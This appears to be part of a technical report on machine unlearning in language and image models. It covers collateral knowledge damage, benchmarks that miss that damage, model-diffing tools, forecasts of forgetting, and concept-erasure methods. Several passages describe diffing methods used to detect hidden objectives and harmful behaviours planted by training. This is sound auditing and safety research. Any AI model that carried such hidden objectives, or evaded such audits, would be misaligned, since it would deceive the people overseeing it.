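On MMLU, the testing program usually compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four options and takes the highest as the model's answer. Suppose a damaged model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.002, each wrong letter 0.001, and the word "here" almost all the rest. It gets the question right, but if a user asked the same question, it would write "here". For this reason, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) advises against using MMLU to measure usefulness.

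Something similar happened in Ko and colleagues' experiment. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty lowered the model's MMLU score by only 1.9 points, but when they asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the model repeated the word "here" over and over.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods and concluded that MMLU does not show how much methods like NPO damage free-form answers. *RA²* had models write out the answers to 500 questions from each of two tests. Models trained with gradient ascent produced degenerate text throughout, whether or not the training included ordinary loss on a retain set.

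A test that requires written answers can still miss the damage if its questions are about other topics. The RMU model, for example, lost only 0.3 points on MT-Bench, which requires written answers.

### How to search for knowledge holes

A knowledge hole is a valid question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, and that can't be answered from the forget set. Ko and colleagues first looked for holes where they expected them, then trained a second model to find more.

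They began with keywords from the forget set. For RMU, they took five keywords from each of 200 biology texts and had a language model write a harmless question about each keyword. If a harmful text gave instructions for mixing two chemicals, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and those answerable from the forget set, leaving 105 of the 1,000. These are the related harmless questions in the first table.

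The fourth condition probably removed most of them. The researchers suspect that so few survived because the PubMed papers contain a lot of harmless biology. If a paper explains how a common virus enters a cell, a question about that doesn't count as a knowledge hole, even if a student who asks it gets gibberish. The number of holes can therefore understate what users lose.

To look further afield, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. It started from the keyword questions and others based on the retain set. Each time it wrote a question $q$, the unlearned model gave an answer $r$, and a judge model scored the pair:

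$$J(q,r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the question is invalid},\\ 10 & \text{if it is valid and the answer is gibberish},\\ c(q,r) & \text{otherwise}. \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse answers. The question writer also earned a bonus for questions that differed from its earlier ones in wording and meaning, since otherwise it could have kept repeating one successful question.

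The researchers kept every question that scored 10 and passed it through the same filter. They then removed near-duplicates and chose a varied subset. For RMU, this reduced 1,627 questions to 359 and finally to 75.

The RMU model's failures were still mostly about viruses, vaccines and related biology, so the search had not moved far from the forget set. Models trained with the gradient-based methods also failed on questions about food, folklore and entertainment. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered a question about catching butterflies with a string of repeated characters.

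Because the researchers kept only answers that the judge labeled gibberish, the search would miss a fluent answer that gets a fact about a virus wrong. The filter also didn't check that the original model had answered well. The original model averaged 7.7 out of 10 on the questions found for RMU, but only about 6 on those found for the three gradient-based methods.

### What the 98.7% figure means

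The unlearned RMU model got the lowest possible score, 1 out of 10, on 74 of the 75 questions the search found (98.7%).

Ko and colleagues selected those questions because the model had answered them with gibberish, so a figure near 100% was almost guaranteed. It shows only that the answers also scored badly under a separate rating scheme, not how often the model fails in ordinary use.

The keyword questions are more informative, because the researchers chose them without looking at the unlearned model's answers. The RMU model scored 1 on 45.7% of its answers to these questions, and the original model on none. But the questions all concern topics near the forget set, and we don't know how often people ask about those. Estimating the failure rate in ordinary use would require a random sample of real users' questions.

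Benchmarks again missed the damage when Ko and colleagues repeated Yao and colleagues' method three times, updating all of the model's weights instead of a small added set. The average score fell from 7.3 to 5.2 on the keyword questions but only from 6.70 to 6.62 on MT-Bench. The keyword scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about two points.

Much of the damage came late in training. In the original run of Yao and colleagues' method, 4% of the model's responses on the forget set were still harmful after 600 steps, and its keyword score was 7.0. After 740 steps, none were harmful, but the keyword score had dropped to 3.4. This fits the earlier prediction that damage from gradient ascent accelerates. Stopping at 600 steps would not have avoided all the damage, though, because the search also found questions that the 600-step model answered with gibberish.

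### Two attempts to repair the holes

If a search can find the holes, an obvious repair is to train the model on them. Ko and colleagues took a model unlearned with Yao and colleagues' method, fine-tuned it on the questions they had found, and then searched it again.

| Repair | Harmful responses on the forget set | Score on keyword questions | Score on holes used in the repair | Score on newly found holes |
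|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.5 | 1.1 | – |
| Ordinary loss | 10% | 7.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| KL penalty | 90% | 7.2 | 5.8 | 2.3 |

Both repairs restored answers to the keyword questions but also brought back harmful content. The KL version nearly undid the unlearning. Copying the original model on harmless questions probably also made the repaired model behave more like the original on harmful ones.

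In the second attempt, they put the holes into the retain set and unlearned the original model again. To keep the retain set at 817 examples, they used 600 questions from the search, 100 keyword questions and only 117 from TruthfulQA. They repeated this for three rounds, searching each resulting model for new holes.

Harmful responses did not return, but the repair was weak. After one round, the average score on the 600 included questions had risen only from 1.1 to 2.2, and 62% of the answers still scored below 2. The keyword score rose from 3.5 to 6.1 in the first round, then fell to 2.4 and rose again to 4.7. Most of the keyword questions were in the retain set by then, so even these scores partly reflect performance on the preservation data.

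Each search found new holes, with an average score of about 1.1. Ko and colleagues take this as evidence that fixing some holes opens others. The new holes are real, but the average score doesn't show whether there were fewer of them, because each search keeps only questions that the model fails. Failures per thousand attempts would have been a better measure. Cutting 700 TruthfulQA questions from the retain set may also have left some knowledge unprotected.

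### Holes in models that handle images

In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar damage in models that answer questions about pictures. They suspected that unlearning a harmful answer also damages the harmless structure of that answer, such as a list of steps or a phrase like "fill A with B". They built 800 prompts that reuse these structures for safe subjects, such as a request for more ways to open a stuck jar.

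The table shows some of their results. MM-Vet is a general test for such models, and attack success is the share of harmful requests that a model gave a harmful answer to. SPAR is their own method, described below.

| Model | Method | Attack success | MM-Vet | Quality on the 800 prompts (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 65.0% | 23.8 | 7.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RMU | 0.0% | 25.3 | 1.5 |
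| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Trained to say "I don't know" | 5.4% | 23.4 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SPAR | 0.0% | 25.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Original | 17.0% | 47.3 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | RMU | 0.0% | 44.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 24.8% | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SPAR | 80.3% | 54.0 | 7.2 |

RMU barely changed MM-Vet scores but ruined both models' answers to the harmless prompts. You et al. say that every standard method caused holes, but the KL penalty on Qwen did not. That model kept its answer quality because it had unlearned nothing, and attacks on it succeeded more often than before. NPO damaged both models so badly that they scored zero on MM-Vet, so the usual test was enough to detect the damage.

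SPAR is designed to make a model forget harmful content without forgetting the general structure of an answer. It filters the strongest patterns out of the model's activations before applying the forgetting loss, and trains the model on the harmful answers with names and other specific words masked. This worked well on LLaVA but raised attack success on Qwen from 17% to 80%. When the researchers turned the filter off, attack success on Qwen fell to 18.7%. They suspect that the filter treated Qwen's refusal behavior as a general pattern.

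The LLaVA score may overstate how well SPAR protects harmless requests outside the test, because the test again resembles the preservation data. SPAR trains on the structure of the harmful answers, and You and colleagues built their test prompts from that same structure.

### Keeping whole subjects out of the preservation data

One way to avoid this is to reserve some subjects for testing. SUITE, a benchmark by Peleg and colleagues, arranges related topics in 16 levels of distance from the forget topic. When the forget topic is the Challenger disaster, the closest level covers other facts about the shuttle, and more distant levels include other accidents and space missions. SUITE's training data excludes the five most distant levels.

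It also tests two other kinds of resemblance. Some questions copy the wording of the forget set, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Others share a word with it, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the models trained on the older benchmark's data.

| Method | General knowledge | More distant topics | Similar wording | Shared word |
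|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0 | 47.6 | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary loss | 64.0 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 85.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| RMU | 84.0 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 56.0 |

With NPO, the general knowledge score fell by one point, while the other three scores fell by about ten. RMU did the most damage on questions that shared a word with the forget set. When Peleg and colleagues asked the RMU model which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", it repeatedly wrote "Answer".

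These results come from one forget topic and one small model. A test like this also finds damage only in the subjects its designers thought of. SUITE consists mostly of factual questions, so it could miss a loss of programming ability, much as the locality test does in model editing.

### Comparing the two models' answers

Researchers can give both models many prompts and look for patterns in how their answers differ, without choosing subjects in advance. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They sort prompts into groups, and a language model proposes a description of one difference between the two models' answers in each group. A second language model then uses that description to judge which model wrote each of a new set of answers. They keep the description only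 if it helps more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

They applied this to a Llama-2 model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of *Harry Potter*. The results depended heavily on the prompts. Across three runs, none of the 135 proposed differences held up on prompts about personality and values, and on TruthfulQA an average of fewer than one in 15 did. On prompts that ask a model to continue a sentence, often about a person, an average of 10 out of 50 held up. The unlearned model left blanks, got people's roles wrong and gave vaguer answers.

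The damage was mild. Given a typical description, the second model could correctly rank a pair of answers, one from each model, about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But a developer who tested only with TruthfulQA would probably have concluded that there was no damage.

Pope and colleagues also compared a Llama-3 model before and after ten factual edits. The edited model kept mentioning Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, even when describing entertainers. One of the edits involved Tirana, Albania's capital.

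Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used 1,000 prompts from real conversations to compare a Qwen model before and after training on risky financial advice. They found that the trained model had begun to give harmful advice and that its average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. When they tested a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman, they found only side effects, such as shorter answers and invented facts. The assumption itself rarely affected its answers to those prompts.

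Comparing typical answers can therefore reveal damage that nobody thought to test for, but only if the prompts trigger it often enough. A model that has lost its knowledge of one family of viruses could easily pass this comparison if few of the prompts ask about those viruses.

### Looking for the largest differences in probability

A model's probabilities can change before its answers do. Kempf and colleagues also searched for the tokens where two models' predictions differed most, measured by KL divergence, and mostly found differences in formatting. A large divergence may only mean that one model is more likely to use bullet points, while a small one can be enough to change the single word that makes an answer correct.

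*Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens whose raw scores rise across many texts. It can reveal what a model was fine-tuned to do even from text on unrelated subjects, and it detected hidden objectives that an earlier method missed. A list of such tokens might show that a model's handling of biology had changed, but we would still have to question the model to learn what it could no longer answer.

Another approach exaggerates the change. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, Aranguri and McGrath generate text from the scores

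$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}),$$

where $z$ is a token's raw score and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If training raised a token's score from 1.0 to 1.5, an $\alpha$ of 20 would raise it to 11.5.

They fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked one question about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With an $\alpha$ of 0.3, it did so once in 30. In another test, a small OLMo model still refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts after the first 5% of a reinforcement-learning run. With amplification, it complied once in 25 attempts. The fully trained model complied once in 100 attempts without amplification, so the method had given an early warning.

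The researchers point out that the amplified rates overstate how common a behaviour is. They looked for harmful behaviour that training had added, not knowledge it had removed. Lost knowledge might be harder to find this way, because too much amplification makes any model incoherent, and incoherence is also the main symptom of a knowledge hole.

### Comparing internal features

Researchers can also compare the two models' internal activations by training a separate network, called a crosscoder, to break both sets down into features. These are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. A feature that appears in only one model may point to a difference in behaviour.

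Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) describes a version that can compare models with different designs. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, it found a feature linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Suppressing the feature let the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which is good evidence that the feature affects the model's behaviour. But a single comparison can flag thousands of features, few of which matter, and the researchers had not yet tried the method on frontier models.

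It is also hard to tell which differences training caused. A study published on Anthropic's interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, used a crosscoder to compare a model before and after training that gave it a hidden harmful behaviour. The crosscoder found the relevant features but couldn't separate them from many unrelated changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a partial remedy that adapts the feature dictionary to the new data and the new model in separate stages. Features that emerge only with both the new data and the new model probably come from the training.

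These studies looked for behaviour a model had gained. After unlearning, a model might still have a feature for viruses but no longer be able to use it to write a correct answer. A list of features found in only one model would not show that loss.

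## Can the damage be predicted before training?

The searches in the previous section all need a finished model, so a developer learns about the damage only after paying for the training run. A forecast made before training could show which subjects are at risk, or that a forget set is too risky to use.

Su, Shah and Le tried to predict the damage in *PreUnlearn*. They sorted WikiText passages into ten topics using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small network assigns to texts so that similar subjects get similar lists. They drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic and unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to copy its own predictions with the scores of the unwanted tokens lowered.

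The main measure of damage was the factor by which perplexity increased. For Llama under gradient ascent, multiple-choice questions based on the passages provided a second measure.

| Passages tested | Growth in perplexity | Accuracy before unlearning | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 times | 61.4% | 9.3 points |
| Same topic | 3.80 times | 57.9% | 3.6 points |
| Other topics | 2.42 times | 59.0% | 2.9 points |

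Average perplexity growth followed this order for both models and all three methods, but the difference between the same topic and other topics was much smaller on the questions. The model still answered over half the questions about passages it was supposed to forget, so a fivefold rise in perplexity can leave a lot of knowledge in place.

Gradient ascent, which had no retain loss, did by far the most damage. On Qwen, it increased perplexity on the forget set by a factor of 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL increased it by factors of 1.05 to 1.65 across both models.

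### The collateral damage ratio

A method that forgets more will usually do more damage, so Su, Shah and Le divide one by the other:

$$\rho = \frac{\log g_e}{\log g_f}.$$

Here $g_e$ is the factor by which perplexity grows on the set under evaluation, and $g_f$ is the factor for the forget set. Suppose perplexity rises from 10 to 40 on the forget set and from 12 to 24 on some other passages. The ratio is $\log 2/\log 4$, or 0.5. A ratio of 0 means perplexity did not grow on the other passages, and a ratio above 1 means it grew by a larger factor there than on the forget set. The average growth figures in the table give ratios of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

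The ratio becomes unstable when a method forgets very little. Suppose perplexity on the forget set grows by 5%. The ratio is 0.41 if perplexity elsewhere grows by 2%, and 0.80 if it grows by 4%, although the two extra percentage points hardly matter to a user.

### Predicting the ratio from the texts

The predictor receives 80 numbers for each pair of forget set and evaluated set. Some measure a property of one set, such as the length of its passages, the variety of its vocabulary or how tightly its embeddings cluster. Others compare the two sets, for example by the distance between their average embeddings. The predictor uses no gradients and no measurements taken after unlearning the forget set.

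Predictors of the damage have to be trained on earlier unlearning runs. Su, Shah and Le trained three standard kinds of regression model on 90 forget sets from nine topics. In cross-validation, they left out one topic at a time and predicted the damage from its forget sets. They then tested the predictors on a tenth topic they had kept aside.

The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The last column is for the kind of regression that did best in cross-validation.

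| Model | Unlearning method | Cross-validation, best | Tenth topic, best | Tenth topic, cross-validation winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama | NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Llama | UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Qwen | Gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | NPO | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Qwen | UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The last column is the most realistic, because a developer has to choose a predictor before seeing the damage. In that column, the forecasts are good for UNDIAL and moderate for the other two, though one held-out topic is a small test.

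To decide what to check first, a developer only needs to rank the risks correctly. The paper's results on ranking are inconsistent. For UNDIAL, one analysis gives rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Another analysis, also using cross-validation by topic, gives 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

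The bigger limitation for choosing preservation data is that *PreUnlearn* varied the forget set but never paired the same forget set with different kinds of retain set. Each forget set came with 50 retained passages from its own topic, and the predictor doesn't take those passages as an input. A developer can therefore use the forecast to identify subjects at risk, but not to determine whether adding passages on those subjects would protect them.

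### Wording, topic or the model's own representations?

The strongest single input was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, which mostly reflects topic. On Llama, using all 80 inputs instead of only topic information raised the predictors' rank correlation from 0.43 to 0.54 for gradient ascent and from 0.35 to 0.56 for NPO, but left it almost unchanged for UNDIAL (0.60 to 0.59). Topic therefore accounted for all the predictive power under UNDIAL but not under the other methods.

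This doesn't contradict Chang and Lee's finding that performance fell most on similarly worded questions. WikiText passages are all encyclopedic prose with no repeated question template, so *PreUnlearn* had little chance to detect that effect.

Its embeddings also come from a separate network, and two subjects that look unrelated to that network may still rely on the same internal components in the model being unlearned. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, measured closeness inside the model being unlearned. They put two names into the same prompts and compared the model's activations at those names, layer by layer. They first rescaled the activations to remove patterns common to all names, which would otherwise make every pair look similar. Two names counted as overlapping if their cosine similarity reached 0.9 in any layer.

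They then unlearned names that overlapped with something that was not meant to be removed, and had another model score answers about it from 0 to 1. Averaged over 12 settings, that score fell by 0.331, while scores on unrelated names fell by 0.082. When they unlearned the same number of randomly chosen names instead, the two scores fell by only 0.052 and 0.027, respectively. The overlapping names shared almost no spelling, so similar wording can't explain the difference.

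Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation. The average similarity in meaning between overlapping names was 0.66, but without a figure for random pairs we can't tell whether that is high. The random requests also matched the others in size but not in how thoroughly the model forgot them. The overlap depended on context. In a sample of 30 pairs, similarity was almost perfect for the names alone but 0.26 when the names appeared in questions, compared with about 0.13 for unrelated names. The unlearning used no retained examples, as with gradient ascent in *PreUnlearn*.

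### A study in which similarity predicted almost nothing

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, reached a very different result. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B separately on 85 ordinary tasks and measured how much its log perplexity rose on about 140,000 documents from its pretraining data. They checked whether the rise was larger for documents more similar to the task.

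| Measure of closeness between task and document | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | −0.049 |
| The model's internal representations | 0.021 |
| Overlap of their gradients | 0.061 |
| Document's gradient and the actual weight change | −0.003 |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with this report's theory. It is the first-order calculation itself, applied to the actual weight change from training, and it failed completely. One possible explanation is that Jin and Ren compressed the gradients with a random projection, which adds noise that could hide a weak relationship.

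These correlations aren't directly comparable with those in *PreUnlearn*. Jin and Ren looked at single documents, while *PreUnlearn* averaged over sets of passages, which removes much of the noise. *PreUnlearn* also included passages on the same topic as the forget set. Jin and Ren compared instruction tasks with random web pages, which are nearly always far apart, and a distance measure can't predict much when the distances hardly vary. Finally, Jin and Ren taught the model new tasks, while *PreUnlearn* studied unlearning. The conflict may therefore be smaller than it looks, but it is still a reason not to assume that a similarity score will predict damage in ordinary fine-tuning.

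### Some knowledge is fragile whatever the model learns

The document itself did predict forgetting in Jin and Ren's experiments. They gave each document a fragility score and each task a destructiveness score. The product of the two explained over half the variation in forgetting. Adding two more pairs of scores, which let different tasks damage different documents, raised the share to at least 69% for OLMo's one- and seven-billion-parameter models. Forgetting followed more complicated patterns in newer models.

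A developer can forecast forgetting much as a film site predicts a viewer's ratings from those of similar viewers. After fine-tuning on a new task, they measure the damage on 30 examples, find earlier tasks that caused similar damage, and use those to predict the damage to the remaining examples. For an instruction-tuned OLMo model, the forecast of which answers would become wrong had an F1 score of 58.2, against 6.4 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of forecasts that were right with the share of forgotten answers that were predicted, and 100 is perfect. A simpler forecast that added a task effect to an example effect scored 55.8, so most of the success came from knowing which examples are fragile and which tasks are destructive. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the best score was 44.1.

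The method also needs at least the first tenth of a training run before it can make a forecast. An earlier method, from Jin and Ren's *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), needs no run on the new example. Jin and Ren corrected mistakes in small language models one at a time and recorded which old answers each correction made wrong. They then trained a second network on these records to forecast the effect of further corrections. On a 400-million-parameter model, the network scored 67.2, while a rule that always predicted the most frequently forgotten examples scored 55.8. On a three-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 43.0 and 41.4.

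Even these imperfect forecasts helped the researchers choose replay data. When they corrected a series of mistakes in the smaller model, it lost 9.3% of its old correct answers without replay, 5.8% with random replay and 1.6% with replay of the examples their network predicted it would forget. They measured these losses on the pool that supplied the replay examples, but reported the same trend on separate validation data.

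The gains were more limited in the later work. Replaying the forecast examples significantly reduced forgetting on documents kept out of the replay data, but on standard benchmarks the researchers found no significant advantage over random replay.

### How far can a local prediction reach?

The first-order theory should be more accurate for small weight changes. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, made small changes to the weights of six models and predicted the effect on individual facts. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was at least 0.974. But five preregistered predictions failed, all about which facts a full training run would erase. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had tested the theory on.

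They then tried to put an upper limit on the chance of losing each fact. A fact's margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a margin of 1.1. The limit is

$$U = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\,[\,V + c\,(a-R)/3\,]}\right), \qquad R < a.$$

Here $a$ is how far the margin stays above a boundary near zero in a reference run, $V$ estimates how much the margin varies with the order of the training examples, and $c$ is the most that one step's randomness can move the margin. $R$ measures how much the fact's sensitivity to changes in the weights shifts during training. With $a=1$, $V=0.1$, $c=0.1$ and $R=0$, the chance of losing the fact is at most 2.4%. If $R$ is 0.4, the bound rises to 22%.

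Su and Zhang classified a fact as safe when the limit was below 5%. Across 112 combinations of model, data and settings, no model forgot a fact classified as safe. But the rule covered only 23.8% of the facts that survived the reference run. Ignoring $R$ raised that to 81%, but the limit then failed in 14 of the 112 combinations.

The measurements took about as much compute as 38 of the short training runs they were meant to predict. A developer who plans to train once would do better to train the model and test it. The experiments trained models on new facts without any preservation data, so they don't show whether the limits would hold during unlearning.

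### Forecasts that use the retain set

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed a score that does depend on the retain set. Their Entanglement Score adds the spread of embeddings within the retain set to the spread within the forget set, and divides by how far apart the two averages are:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\text{spread}_R + \text{spread}_F}{\tfrac12\left(\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2 + \|\mu_F-\mu\|^2\right)}.$$

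Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are the average embeddings of the retained and forgotten sets, $\mu$ is the average of all the data, and each spread is a set's average squared distance from its mean. If retained examples lie at 0 and 2 on a line and forgotten ones at 4 and 6, the score is 0.5. Moving the forgotten ones to 2 and 4 raises the score to 2. In image classifiers, every unlearning method that Zhao and colleagues tested did worse on highly entangled sets.

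*Instance-Level Difficulty* (2024) objects that averages can mislead. If retained examples lie at −10 and 10 and forgotten ones at −1 and 1, both averages are zero, so the score is infinite even though no retained example is near a forgotten one.

Wybitul and colleagues used the score, alongside two other measures, to check how well their six language models separated biology from other subjects. The models that separated them better generally lost less in unlearning. But a single score for the whole retain set can't show which questions a model will get worse at answering. Both studies also used all the remaining data of a given kind as the retain set, without trying different samples of it.

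Dolgova and Stich's theory of random labelling, for a linear model that also trains to convergence on the whole retain set, gives a forecast for each question. Write the question's input as a combination of retained and forgotten inputs, $x_q = X_R^\top v_R + X_F^\top v_F$, where $v_R$ and $v_F$ hold the amounts of each. Compared with retraining, the model's score on the question changes by

$$-\,\langle \theta_{\text{retrain}},\, X_F^\top v_F\rangle,$$

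so it loses whatever the forgotten part contributed.

In the earlier example, the retained input was $(1,0)$ and the forgotten input was $(1,1)$. The question, $(1,0.5)$, was the average of the two, and its score fell from 2 to 1. Suppose the retained input is instead $(1,0.4)$, again with a score of 2. The question is then five-sixths retained input and one-sixth forgotten input, and its score falls only from 2.07 to 1.67. Using a retained input closer to the question cuts the predicted damage by more than half. Nobody has tested this formula on a language model, where training stops long before convergence and the retain set is only a sample.

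There is a little evidence on how preservation data changes the pattern of forgetting in a real language model. Jin and Ren compared which documents OLMo-7B forgot under different kinds of replay, counting only documents that were never replayed. The correlation in forgetting was 0.94 between two runs without replay that differed only in their random seed, and 0.77 between runs that replayed random examples and runs that replayed examples forecast to be forgotten. The choice of replay data therefore seems to matter somewhat, but mostly the same documents remain fragile. Both kinds of replay used small amounts of data from the same broad corpus, so replay data deliberately chosen from different subjects might have had a larger effect.

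A developer could also include the preservation data in a short trial run. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses the drop in performance on an unrelated task after a few training steps as a warning of later forgetting. Repeating the trial with each candidate retain set would show that set's effect without requiring a theory of similarity. In unlearning, however, a short trial may end before the damage begins, since most of the damage in Ko and colleagues' gradient ascent run came late.

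## Can better preservation data or projection remove the damage?

Developers who know which abilities are at risk can add examples of them to the preservation data. They can also restrict the direction of each safety update so that it avoids general abilities, or change the model selectively enough that they need no preservation data. Any of these remedies can look successful if the tests cover only the protected material, as TruthfulQA did in Ko and colleagues' experiment. The most useful results therefore come from testing abilities that were missing from the data used to protect the model.

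### Protecting whatever changes most

Researchers working on text-to-image models were the first to search, during training, for the ability being damaged most. These models start from random noise and repeatedly predict which part of it to remove, guided by a written prompt. Concept erasure makes a model unable to draw something, such as nudity. A common method trains the model to predict, for the unwanted prompt, the noise it used to predict for a neutral one, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. Developers often used a neutral prompt as preservation data too, hoping that if the model's predictions for that prompt stayed stable, its predictions for everything else would as well.

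Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased either "nudity" or "garbage truck" from the model. Before and after each erasure, they generated 200 images for each of a range of other concepts and scored how well the images matched their prompts. Erasing nudity badly damaged "women", "men" and "person", while erasing garbage trucks damaged "boat", "car" and "bus". Scores for the neutral prompts hardly changed in either case, so a penalty on changes to those prompts' outputs has little to correct and offers little protection.

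They then erased garbage trucks again while preserving different concepts. Preserving "road" damaged the other concepts less than preserving an empty prompt, and repeatedly finding and preserving the most affected concept worked best. When they erased nudity, preserving "person" also did less damage than preserving a neutral prompt.

Their method, adversarial preservation, solves

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{c_a}\;\; \|\epsilon_{\theta}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_n)\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\theta}(c_a)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_a)\|_2^2 .$$

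$\epsilon_\theta(c)$ is the noise the model predicts for prompt $c$, and $\theta_0$ again stands for the original weights. The model should erase $c_e$ by treating it like the neutral prompt $c_n$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the model must preserve $c_a$.

Each training step first searches a list of concepts for the one whose prediction has moved furthest from the original model's. To do this, the program puts a weight on every concept and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent. It then updates the model to erase the target and pull that concept's prediction back towards the original. When the researchers instead let the program search the whole space of possible prompts, it soon settled on plain backgrounds in the target's colour, which were useless as preservation data.

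In one test, they erased five of ten kinds of object at once and used an image classifier to check which kinds the model could still draw. They did this for four different sets of five and compared the results with those of three earlier erasure methods.

| Method | Images without the erased object | Images with the requested other object |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 100.0% | 23.4% |
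| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4% | 44.2% |
| Adversarial preservation | 98.6% | 55.2% |

Adversarial preservation did the least damage, but the model still lost almost a third of its ability to draw the other objects. Results varied by about ten points depending on which objects were chosen, and the methods differ in more than the concept they preserve. When Bui and colleagues erased painters' styles, UCE disturbed the remaining styles less than adversarial preservation did.

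The search covers every concept not marked for erasure, so it could have protected the same objects that appeared in the test. In a fairer check, the researchers erased nudity and then tested the model on 30,000 ordinary image captions. They measured FID, a distance between sets of images that is lower when the sets are more alike. Adversarial preservation scored 15.52, slightly better than the best earlier method's 15.98.

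Ko and colleagues also searched for damage in their failed attempt to repair knowledge holes, but only after each complete unlearning run. Searching before every update catches damage earlier. But in a language model, the search would have to cover whole questions instead of a list of short concepts, so each step would take far more computation.

### Protecting many concepts at once

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, protect a whole list of concepts and don't change the model's weights. Their method, CARE, acts while the model is generating an image. Each word of the prompt influences the image through a vector called its value. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes the part of each value that points the same way as the erased concept's value, $t$. But Snoopy's value also contains features that all cartoon characters share, so removing it damages Mickey Mouse.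 CARE instead removes the direction

$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t,$$

where the rows of $B$ are the values of $M$ retained concepts and $\gamma$ controls the balance between erasing and preserving. MEMIT uses the same kind of inverse to steer edits away from directions common in Wikipedia.

Suppose the first coordinate of a value stands for a cartoon look and the second for Snoopy alone. Snoopy's value is $(1,1)$, and every retained character, such as Mickey, has the value $(1,0)$. Removing the direction $(1,1)$ turns Mickey's value into $(0.5,-0.5)$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, CARE instead removes a direction proportional to $(1,3)$, which turns Mickey's value into $(0.9,-0.3)$ and so moves it less than half as far. Snoopy's value becomes $(0.6,-0.2)$, which keeps much of the cartoon look but loses the part specific to Snoopy.

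When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy, the FID for Mickey Mouse was 4.4 with CARE and 5.7 with AdaVD, and CARE also erased Snoopy slightly better. When they erased both characters, CARE protected the others better than AdaVD but erased Mickey less completely. After they erased Van Gogh's style, CARE's FID was lower for Caravaggio (4.8 against 6.8) but slightly higher for Andy Warhol (8.6 against 8.4). They call some artists in the art tests "held-out", but this may only mean that they never erased those artists, who could still have been on the retained list.

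### Choosing retained examples near the forget set

Xu and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models in adaptive neighbourhood sampling, part of a reinforcement-learning method for unlearning that they published in October 2026. They choose which examples to emphasise once, before that training begins. They run the model on every retained example, record its internal representation $h_x$, and measure its distance from the forget set:

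$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h_x-\mu_f)^{\top}\,\Sigma_f^{-1}\,(h_x-\mu_f)}.$$

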